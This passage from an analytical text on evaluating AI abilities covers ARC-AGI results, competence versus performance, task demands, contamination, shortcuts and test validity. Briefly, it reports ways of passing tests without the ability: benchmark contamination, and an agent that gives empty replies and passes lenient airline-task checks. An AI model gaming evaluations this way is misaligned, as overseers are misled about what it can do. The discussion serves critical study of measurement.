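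With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. Once the leading models had figured out how a game worked, they generally played it about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI systems would need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually finished.

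By late November 2026 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on all three versions, as long as they had the adapter for the games. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the standard-scaffold scores reported by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
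| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Systems with far less computing power had also caught up by then. In the 2026 competition, whose winning systems can run offline, the top scores were 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how one of the leading systems learns a game. The system guesses a rule, tests it with a short series of moves, and records in a file whether the rule held. Its weights don't change during the game, so everything it learns is in its files and prompt.

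### Does a perfect score show efficient learning?

Developers might train their systems for ARC-AGI-3, as they seem to have done for the grids. The foundation replies that the private games differ from the public ones, and that its official ranking is for systems without special preparation. It also has some evidence that such preparation doesn't carry over. A scaffold that researchers at Duke University built around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on another.

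This reply is good on scaffolds but weaker on training, because outsiders can count a model's moves but not the similar games it practised on. Chollet's 2019 rule was that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. A language model that has read about thousands of video games plainly has more extensive priors than that. The scores support only the conclusion that GPT-6 Astra, given everything it had already learned, needed fewer moves than people to master games it had probably never seen. That is a considerable achievement, but it doesn't show how efficiently the model learned over its whole history, including its training.

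An efficiency score is also based on performance, so it has the same weakness as any other score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributed GPT-5.6's poor result largely to a scaffold that didn't keep the model's reasoning between moves. The model's weights were the same when its reasoning was kept. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both set-ups, on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard scaffold allows comparison on equal terms, and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. Anyone reporting how efficiently a model learns therefore has to specify the set-up as well as the model.

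The number of moves also depends on what the player is trying to do. At launch, the standard prompt included an instruction to win but no warning to the model that extra moves would lower its score. The human testers earned their bonus for finishing a game, however many moves they took. A player who explored a level out of curiosity might understand it better than one who hurried through, but would get a lower score.

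### Human priors and human tasks

Gangloff and Hůla (2026) object in *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds* that human visual habits shape the ARC puzzles. People readily see touching cells as one object and colours as categories, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with these conventions. Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar position because they prefer adaptable specialists to general AI. They want to measure systems' skill acquisition without using human cognition as the reference.

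Chollet replies that a human frame of reference is necessary. Any learner must make assumptions about its data, and in his view intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks. The tasks that matter to people are the only range researchers can meaningfully study at present. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to place every possible agent on one scale.

This is a reasonable defence of human tasks, but it doesn't require measuring speed against humans. The foundation also estimates the fewest actions that a player who already understood each game would need to complete it. Dividing that number by the number of actions an agent took would measure efficiency without comparing the agent to people. This measure would be less informative for judging whether a machine learned faster than a person, but it would still be meaningful after machines had overtaken people. The games would still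 rely on human core knowledge.

Gangloff and Hůla also tried to reduce this dependence. Their artificial worlds are six-by-six grids in which every row and column must contain each of the numbers 1 to 6 exactly once. Each world adds two to four more rules from a pool of 49. For example, a rule might require every number in the sixth row to be three higher than the number above it in the first row, starting again from 1 after 6. They trained a small model on 500 worlds and then gave it incomplete grids to fill in. One version received a symbolic description of the rules, another received two solved grids, and a third received no information about the rules.

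This design lets the experimenters control how new each test is. When they combined familiar rules in new ways, the model solved 99 per cent of the puzzles from descriptions and 95 per cent from examples. They also tested rules that were absent from training. For example, they tested a shift of three between the first and sixth rows after training the model on other shifts between those rows and on shifts of three between other rows. When the parts of a new rule had never appeared together in training, the version with descriptions did worse than the version with no information, while the version with examples still did better. A single percentage on "new tasks" would therefore hide the fact that a model can do very well at one degree of novelty and fail at the next.

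This is perhaps the most practical substitute for generalisation difficulty so far, because it controls novelty by construction and doesn't require calculating K. However, it doesn't compare the efficiency of different kinds of learner, and it is still subject to human influence, since Gangloff and Hůla chose many of their rules for their similarity to popular Sudoku variants.

### Efficiency or final ability

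A hospital would rather hire the better of two surgeons than the one who qualified sooner. Chollet can agree, since he never denied that skill matters most when the job is fixed. But his formula can rank learners oddly when their limits differ. Suppose a quick learner never gets beyond 80 per cent at some task, while a slow learner eventually reaches 95. The quick learner scores higher if the required skill is 80 per cent, but scores zero if it is 95. Chollet offers a second version of the formula that uses each system's own highest skill. With the ratios from the card game, the quick learner would score 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, and the slow learner 0.95 × 0.125, or about 0.12, although most employers would prefer the slow learner once it had finished training.

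Slow learning is also less of a drawback in machines than in people. Every new surgeon has to train for years, but once one machine has learned a task, its developer can copy the result very cheaply. If a task is common and there are plenty of examples, it may be sensible to train a machine on a large number of them, even if it learns slowly.

Efficiency matters more when examples are scarce, as with a new disease, and most when nobody has solved the problem yet. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced with Claude as an example of the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests. Claude had read an enormous amount of mathematics first, which does not make the proof less valuable. But training data could not have included a proof that nobody had found, so at least the last part of that skill could not have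 come from the data.

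## Failing a test despite having the ability

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 did badly on ARC-AGI-3 largely because the scaffold discarded its reasoning between moves. People explain Tom's 54 similarly, saying he could do the algebra but the fever made it hard for him to show it. Such explanations are often right but easy to make up. Linguists and psychologists have used them for decades and have found ways to test them.

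### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, the speaker's use of it on a particular occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake, despite knowing the past tense of "swim". Most English speakers also get lost in "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was stale". They know the grammatical rule, which they follow easily in "The cheese the rat ate was stale", but lack the working memory to apply it twice in one sentence. By contrast, someone who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they never learned the language lacks the competence.

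Competence in this sense is close to ability, and whatever keeps it from showing resembles the masks that philosophers describe for dispositions. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik demonstrated in an experiment that animals can know something without showing it. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze day after day. The first group always found food at the end, the second never did, and the third found food only from day 11 onwards.

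Macmillan's *Latent Learning* charts the errors. The first group, which always had food, made steadily fewer errors, while the second group went on making many. The third group's errors dropped sharply on day 12, after a single meal. According to *Tell me why*, a paper on memory, these rats caught up with the first group and even did better. The first group's gradual improvement shows that rats don't learn the maze overnight when given food, so the third group must have learned its way around during the ten days without food, when it had no reason to hurry to the end. Tolman called this *latent learning*, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour at the time (Ormrod, 2008). Counting errors on day 10 would have underestimated how well these rats knew the maze.

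Unlike the rats, a person may be motivated to answer but unable to communicate the answer. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had lost his speech and communicated slowly through special equipment. A conventional intelligence test would have put him at a severe disadvantage, although nobody doubted his intelligence. They also describe Kate Allatt, who people thought was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking.

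Their remedy is to give everyone the same task and adapt the *interface*, which is how the subject receives questions and gives answers. A fair interface neither adds information about the task nor hides any. An alphabet board for someone who can only blink would meet this condition, but an assistant who completed their answers by guessing would not.

### Comparing machines with people fairly

One image-recognition program labelled a pattern of visual noise a crossword puzzle, and another took an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Many researchers concluded from mistakes like these that the programs worked quite differently from human vision. Firestone replied in 2020 that psychologists who compare infants or apes with adults don't draw such conclusions until they have ruled out more superficial reasons for failure.

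Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they know nothing about gravity or just that they have poor control of their hands. Experimenters removed the need for hand control by showing infants puppet shows. The infants stared longer at objects that floated in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, apparently because they expected unsupported things to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that he lacked the ability to learn a language and not just the right vocal tract.

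Firestone wanted researchers to treat machines in the same way. The program that labeled an image of noise "crossword puzzle" had to choose from a fixed list that did not include "noise". When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from a similarly restricted set of labels, such as "crossword puzzle" and "bagel", people agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. By contrast, nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone found no similar restriction that could explain their failure. Those networks are now outdated, and the leading models of 2026 solve nearly all the ARC grid puzzles, some of which depend on matching shapes, though developers usually supply the grids as numbers rather than pictures.

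In one of Firestone's examples, networks trained on ordinary photographs classified an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the answer, and these networks classified such images by shape. This is good evidence that the networks could learn to use shape, but it doesn't seem to show that the original networks already had the ability, because training changes the weights.

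### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a researcher can test its grammar by comparing those probabilities. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researcher could instead ask the model in a prompt which word is most likely to come next, but to answer correctly, the model would then have to understand the question as well as the grammar.

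Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. They tested six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5, using three styles of prompt in four experiments. One experiment used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Two others used 735 pairs that differed in grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave results at least as good as any of the prompts. A model's wrong answer to a question about grammar therefore doesn't prove that it hasn't learned the grammar.

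Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands hurt weak models more than strong ones, as they hurt younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. For grammar and word prediction, they compared prompting with direct measurement of the models' probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning, they compared writing out an answer with choosing between given answers. The less demanding method usually gave better results, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models, an effect that was statistically significant in three of the four areas. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and the less demanding tests revealed its abilities earlier.

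The reasoning results are harder to interpret than the grammar results. In one problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though many people first think of $3. A model answering at random would pick the right one of these two answers half the time but would hardly ever write it unaided, so some of the gap between choosing and writing may be luck rather than hidden ability. The smallest models gave slightly higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but much higher probability to odd answers that were neither. With the grammar pairs, both methods offer two options, so guessing can't explain the gap. The gap was still smaller in larger models, though this result was only just significant.

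Language models that write out their reasoning before answering often fail a test when given little room to reason and pass it when given more, even though their weights are the same. This conflicts with the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 argument, reported by Hu and Levy, that models have no hidden competence because their behaviour directly reflects what competence they have, and extra time or resources would not help them. His description was reasonable for models that had to answer immediately.

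People in experiments also usually get help that models don't. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a dispute over sentences with clauses nested inside one another. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in such sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models only the sentences. In 2023 Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, and language models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen. A few examples could hardly have taught a model English grammar, so they probably only showed it what the task was.

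All these models are now obsolete, and no leading model would have trouble telling which sentence about the child was correct. Researchers often can't repeat the direct measurements on today's commercial models, because companies restrict access to the probabilities. But test conditions can still make even the strongest models look much weaker than they are. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that kept its reasoning. Without the scaffold, it was held back by a lack of memory rather than by the wording of a question.

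### When better conditions only shift the answers

A change that raises a score may not have removed an obstacle to showing the ability. Psychologists use the *false-belief test* to study whether someone can keep track of what another person believes. Suppose Ed leaves his keys in the hall, and Seana moves them to the study while he is away. Ed will look in the hall, but young children often say he will look in the study, where the keys are.

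Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 open models on 192 versions of such stories, using the probabilities that the models gave to the two places. In half the versions Ed doesn't see the keys move. In the other half he watches, so his belief is true and the right answer is the study. Half the stories end with Ed going to get the keys, and the other half end with where he "thinks" they are. The order in which the story mentions the places also varies, so always picking the last one doesn't help. These are the results for three sizes of a model called OLMo 2 at the end of its main training:

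| Weights | False belief, "goes" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

"Thinks" mainly makes the models more likely to name the place where the keys used to be, which is right in the false-belief stories and wrong in the true-belief stories. On the true-belief stories, the largest model scores 75 per cent with "goes" but 35 per cent with "thinks". Averaged over both kinds, it scores about 79 per cent with "goes" and 67 per cent with "thinks". Someone who used only the false-belief stories might conclude that "goes" hides the models' ability and "thinks" reveals it, and that the largest model is better than people, who got 83 per cent of those questions right.

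The push makes sense because people seldom say "Ed thinks the keys are in the study" when they know he is right, so "thinks" often implies a mistake. To check that the word was influencing the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues took a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model and calculated how its internal activity differed between the two wordings. Adding this difference to the model's activity on the "goes" stories raised the false-belief score and lowered the true-belief score, as the word itself did.

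Newer training methods don't reliably remove the problem. Across the 17 models, training to follow instructions partly reduced the effect of the wording, but further training for reasoning increased it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open models in which sensitivity to what characters know grew with model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, reports that models now pass false-belief tests but that small changes to a story can still cause them to make mistakes. The larger OLMo models seem to use information about what Ed saw, but this ability is weaker and less consistent than the best column of the table suggests.

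### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, for which they gave puzzles of increasing size to models that reason at length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of discs on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain number of discs, the models' accuracy fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models could not really reason.

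The method is simple. To move n discs, first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the n − 1 discs on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Eight discs therefore take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. The Apple researchers asked for every move in order. If each move takes about ten *tokens*, the words or fragments of words that a model produces one at a time, the answer for fifteen discs would be about 328,000 tokens long. The limit in the main tests was 64,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, so even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly could not have written out the answer.

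Alex Lawsen made this point in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He reported that several models wrote a correct program when asked for one that would print the moves for fifteen discs. He also noticed that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the Apple tests had no solution, and that the models had scored zero for not solving them.

These objections explain the zeros on the largest towers and on the impossible crossings, but not the other failures. By the same estimate, a full answer for twelve discs would fit within the limit, and one for ten discs would take only about 10,000 tokens, yet the models were failing at around eight to ten discs. One model solved five-disc towers, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly but failed a river crossing that takes only 11. The models did little better when the prompt included the method. They also reasoned less as the puzzles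 neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had tokens to spare. The correct programs are only modest evidence of reasoning, because many textbooks include a program for the tower puzzle.

Small slips could explain some of the failures on medium-sized towers. If a model got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete eight discs without a mistake 77 per cent of the time, but ten discs only 36 per cent of the time. Whether such a slip is like "swimmed" depends on what the test is for. Someone who wants to know whether the model understands the puzzle can treat long lists of moves as a distraction, but if the model is needed to carry out a thousand steps without supervision, accuracy over a thousand steps is the ability being tested.

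Later work supports the idea that length was a large part of the difficulty. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved a tower of twenty discs, making more than a million moves without an error. It gave a language model the method and the current position, asked for one move at a time and took votes among repeated answers. The model could apply the rule to a single position, but the accuracy over a million moves came from the whole system, since the surrounding software kept track of the discs and the voting removed mistakes. A current model that can run code can solve the puzzle even more easily by writing a program of a few lines that prints all the moves.

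### Which excuses to accept

Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers are too quick to treat a model's failures as proof that it lacks an ability. They call this *auxiliary oversight* and count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging machines by human standards without good reason. Researchers are quicker to ask whether a model passed a test for the wrong reason than whether it failed for one. A step that is trivial for people may be difficult for a model. In one dispute, models solved puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet, such as changing MNO in the same way that ABC becomes ABE, but did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. Critics concluded that the models could not reason by analogy. Defenders replied that the scrambled version required counting positions in the list, which those models did badly without a tool.

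Comparisons with people suffer from a similar double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the tendency to compare animals or machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. A tester who forgives people's mistakes as lapses of attention but counts every mistake by a model is comparing human competence with machine performance. Human scores also depend on conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving ARC puzzles, warns that its averages reflect what paid internet workers do at a given rate of pay, and that bonuses for correct answers might have changed those averages.

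Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing an ability because a machine doesn't exercise it as people do. A model that adds by a method no human uses can still have the ability to add, provided the method works for new sums. Similarly, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on a theory-of-mind task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence, but relying on such mechanisms doesn't by itself make the success fake.

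An obvious objection to separating ability from performance is that it can excuse any failure. Even if a model lacks an ability, its defenders can always blame a confusing prompt, too little time or interference from some other process. Nothing could then count as evidence that a system lacked an ability, and claims about hidden abilities would be empty.

Millière and Rathkopf's treatment of grammar questions suggests that a task's demand excuses failure only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Counting letters is plausibly separate from seeing an analogy, but handling complicated positions is part of playing chess well, so a chess player can't use a position's complexity as an excuse.

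The better response is to test the excuse. The person offering it should name the obstacle before seeing the new result, remove it without giving away the answer, and check whether performance recovers. The explanation for the rats' poor performance passed such a test, and the group that had food from the start showed that food alone could not have produced the sudden improvement. A similar control for a model is to make the same change for a system known to lack the ability. If that system improves as much, the change probably made the test easier or supplied the answer. The test should also include cases where the opposite answer is right, like the true-belief stories that exposed the effect of the word "thinks".

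If removing the named obstacle doesn't restore performance, the excuse becomes much less plausible. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that removing the obstacle would restore performance 80 per cent of the time if the model has the ability and produce an apparent recovery 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. If nothing improves, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. If a second, independent excuse with the same chances also fails, it falls to about 4 per cent. It never reaches zero, because there might always be another unidentified obstacle. But after several good attempts have failed, as they did with Nim's grammar, it is reasonable to conclude that the ability is missing, at least until someone names a new obstacle and shows that removing it helps.

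## Passing a test without having the ability

A student who finds the exam paper the night before and memorizes the answers might score 95 without being able to do any more algebra than before. Examiners try to prevent this by keeping papers secret and watching the room. Testing a language model requires more safeguards, because its training data may include the test items, it may be able to answer them using shortcuts, its developer may have trained it for that particular test, and the marking may be too lenient.

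### Undeserved marks

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many published benchmarks. *Contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, can therefore be unintentional. One way to detect it is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and compare scores. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 questions to match GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old ones. The strongest models of the time showed little drop. Contamination had probably inflated some scores, but it couldn't explain most of the models' correct answers.

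*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that benchmark makers keep some items secret and add a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and analyses benchmarks, makes visitors prove they are human before reading its records of models' answers, so that bots don't collect the questions for a training set.

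A shortcut is a way to find the right answer without doing what the item is supposed to require. In one well-known benchmark, the test-taker reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues gave a simple program only the second sentence, and it still chose correctly 67 per cent of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. The item writers had tended to use words like "nobody" in contradictions, and the program had learned to associate those words with that answer. Newer tests of logic may have similar weaknesses. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic benchmarks when the prompt instructed it to avoid logical reasoning.

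Jiang and Zhai tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on puzzles that give facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is in front of Dan", and ask whether Amy is in front of Dan. They first trained it on correct answers to puzzles about other relations, and it reached 100 per cent on those relations. On the held-back puzzles about "in front of" and "behind", it scored between 54 and 57 per cent, compared with 56 before the training and 50 for guessing. A different training method, which rewarded answers for being correct and for agreeing across different wordings, raised the score on the held-back puzzles to 81 per cent. Training for a test can therefore teach either the ability or only how to answer the practised type of puzzle, and a score on the practised type doesn't show which. Keeping the test items secret doesn't solve this problem if they closely resemble the practice material, as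 may have happened with ARC's grid puzzles.

Lenient marking can reward a system for doing nothing. In one benchmark, a model acts as an airline's customer service agent, and a program checks whether the booking records end up as they should. Some customers ask for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the records should stay as they are. An agent that gives only empty replies also leaves the records unchanged, so the program passes it just as it would an agent that correctly refused. In 2025 Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks.

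### The same problem in different words

Jiang and Zhai also gave models two versions of each puzzle with the same answer. The second version put the names and facts in a new order and reworded the facts, so "Amy is in front of Bob" might become "Bob is behind Amy". The longest puzzles had 1,024 names and 1,023 facts. OpenAI's GPT-5, set to do very little reasoning, got 76 per cent of the longest puzzles right in their original version, but it gave the same answer to both versions only 67 per cent of the time, including pairs in which both answers were wrong.

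If a model got each version right 76 per cent of the time, independently of the other, it would get both right or both wrong in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64 per cent, of pairs. GPT-5's rate was only slightly higher, so its success on one version was a poor guide to its success on the other. GPT-4.1, an older model, averaged 73 per cent accuracy on the longest puzzles, but its success depended on the wording in 32.7 per cent of pairs, because it got one version right and the other wrong. It got both right in 56.8 per cent of pairs and both wrong in 10.5 per cent.

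Chance accounts for some of this, but reordering the names and facts changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while rephrasing the facts as well lowered GPT-5's accuracy by another 11. Under Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, such rephrasing counts as an irrelevant change, which shouldn't affect a model that is applying the rule.

Consistent answers wouldn't prove that a model followed the whole chain either. The question in every puzzle is about the two people at the ends of the line. If Amy is at the front, she appears in only one fact, which places her in front of somebody. A model that finds this fact can answer correctly without using the other 1,022. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this shortcut and say their puzzles test whether a model applies a rule reliably, not how many steps of inference it can make.

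The later GPT-5.4, with medium or high reasoning effort, was nearly perfect on both versions up to 1,024 names. With 2,048 names and a different layout, it got 94 per cent of the original versions right at high effort but only 65 per cent of the rephrased ones. More reasoning extended the model's reliable range, and a test that stopped at 1,024 names would not have revealed the limit.

### Why exams work better for people

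Teachers usually accept that a student knows what a haiku is after a correct definition and an example or two. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is enough. People could misunderstand haiku in endless ways, but in practice they make only a few kinds of mistake. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a short test will catch the mistake.

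An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that labels every relevant string of text as valid or invalid, and only one such function is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that people can all answer correctly only if they have the correct interpretation. A person who passes the keystone has therefore understood the concept. The same conclusion follows for a language model only if models can't misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do. When a model passes the keystone but has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call it *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

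Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models failed 40 per cent of the time, both when producing an example and when editing one. When judging whether something was an example of the concept, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then said, when asked, that the word didn't rhyme.

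The results show that a good definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept, but they are less convincing about people. Mancoridis and colleagues use selected examples to support their claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, yet many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a story. A definition alone may therefore be a poor keystone for people too. However, when the researchers also required the models to judge several examples correctly, the models' success on further examples improved only modestly. The argument about keystones still applies to current models, but the failure rates don't, because all seven models tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

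IQ tests also rest on the assumption that the test-taker isn't a bundle of programs for common IQ questions, as Legg and Hutter pointed out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007). The short program that Sanghi and Dowe reported in 2003 was little more than such a bundle, yet it beat the human average on some tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wrote in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (2012) that it came from an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester. The program could continue series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 and use a list of 25,143 words to find a prefix or suffix that completed several words. On question types it couldn't handle, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the marks expected from guessing.

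People who are good at continuing number series tend to be fairly good at other kinds of reasoning, so an examiner can use the first ability to predict the others. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that such correlations describe a population, and that nobody has a standard population of machines from which to calculate them. The difficulty of a question also depends on who is answering it. Someone could write a program that gets the hardest questions right and the easiest wrong, which would be very odd for a person.

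A language model could have learned many narrow methods from the tests in its training data, even though nobody wrote programs in it for IQ items. A new item can still show whether a model's method carries over, so *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) goes too far in concluding that human intelligence tests have no validity at all for machines because models have seen so many similar tests. Still, a person would need an impossible memory to fake most exams with narrow methods learned from other tests, let alone to store Block's table.

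Inferring ability from a test score is safer with people than with AI systems, but it isn't always safe. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists carry out the checks their own field recommends, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

### Three accounts of validity

An employer who wants a test to predict sales can compare applicants' scores with what they later sell. Reasoning and anxiety have no comparable outcome to check scores against. For such traits, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that researchers test the score against a set of predictions about the construct. They wanted to defend constructs "evidenced by performance but distinct from it".

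In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Researchers could then find that scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think during painful electric shocks, but not with career aims. Only the anxiety explanation predicts this pattern. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a *nomological network*, which Trochim's *The Nomological Network* translates as "lawful network".

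Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validation as an argument. He holds that anyone who uses a score should set out each step from the performance to the final decision, then defend the weakest ones. On this view, a test is neither valid nor invalid in itself, because the same score may support one use and not another.

Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a simpler definition in 2004, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it, just as thermometers worked before physicists understood heat.

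OpenAI described GSM8K, its math benchmark, as a way to probe models' informal reasoning. On Cronbach and Meehl's approach, if it measures mathematical reasoning, scores should hold up on new problems, and for the strongest models they largely did. Scores on reasoning tests should also correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with their rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. A high score on a reasoning benchmark may therefore mean only that the model is good in general. But reasoning and knowledge might still be distinct abilities that improve together, just as height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase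 with age.

Kane's approach divides the GSM8K argument into steps. The first goes from correct answers to correctly solved problems. It could fail because the benchmark marks only the final number, and a mistake can happen to produce the right one. The second goes from these problems to school arithmetic in general, and contamination weakens it. The third goes from school arithmetic to reasoning, and there may be a last step to a decision, such as using the model as a tutor. In Kane's terms, Bean and colleagues accept the second step, since they judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but question the third, since they want more clarity when people apply the result to logical reasoning.

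On Borsboom's account, a test measures mathematical reasoning in models only if they have that ability and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. If one model outscores another only because it saw more of the questions in training, a difference in reasoning didn't cause the difference in scores. Correlations with other mathematics tests can't rule this out, since a model may have seen those questions too. The account suits a realist about abilities, because an ability that is only a pattern in performances can't cause the performances that make it up.

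For someone choosing a model, Kane's approach seems the most useful because it shows which step needs more evidence. Borsboom's most clearly explains what has gone wrong when a model has memorised the answers, and Cronbach and Meehl's provides most of the methods for detecting this.

### How benchmark makers justify their tests

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine specialists recorded each benchmark's purpose, tasks and scoring, and what its makers concluded. Seventy-eight per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was claimed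 to measure, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

These figures depend on judgement, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But the figure for statistics is low enough that some disagreement would hardly change the conclusion. On a 200-item benchmark, a model that scores 60 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a ranking without margins of error can easily put the wrong model first.

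Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure and measure only that, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of any material they reuse. They also recommend preparing for contamination, using statistics, studying the models' errors and justifying the whole design. Reused exam questions, for example, may not be representative. When an exam forbids calculators, examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score may not predict how well it handles harder ones.

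Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *ECBD*, adapt a method from educational testing that begins earlier, with who will use the score and for what. The designer then makes decisions in five areas:

- which capabilities to measure
- what items could provide evidence of them
- how to present the items to each model
- which items to include, and how many
- how to turn responses into scores

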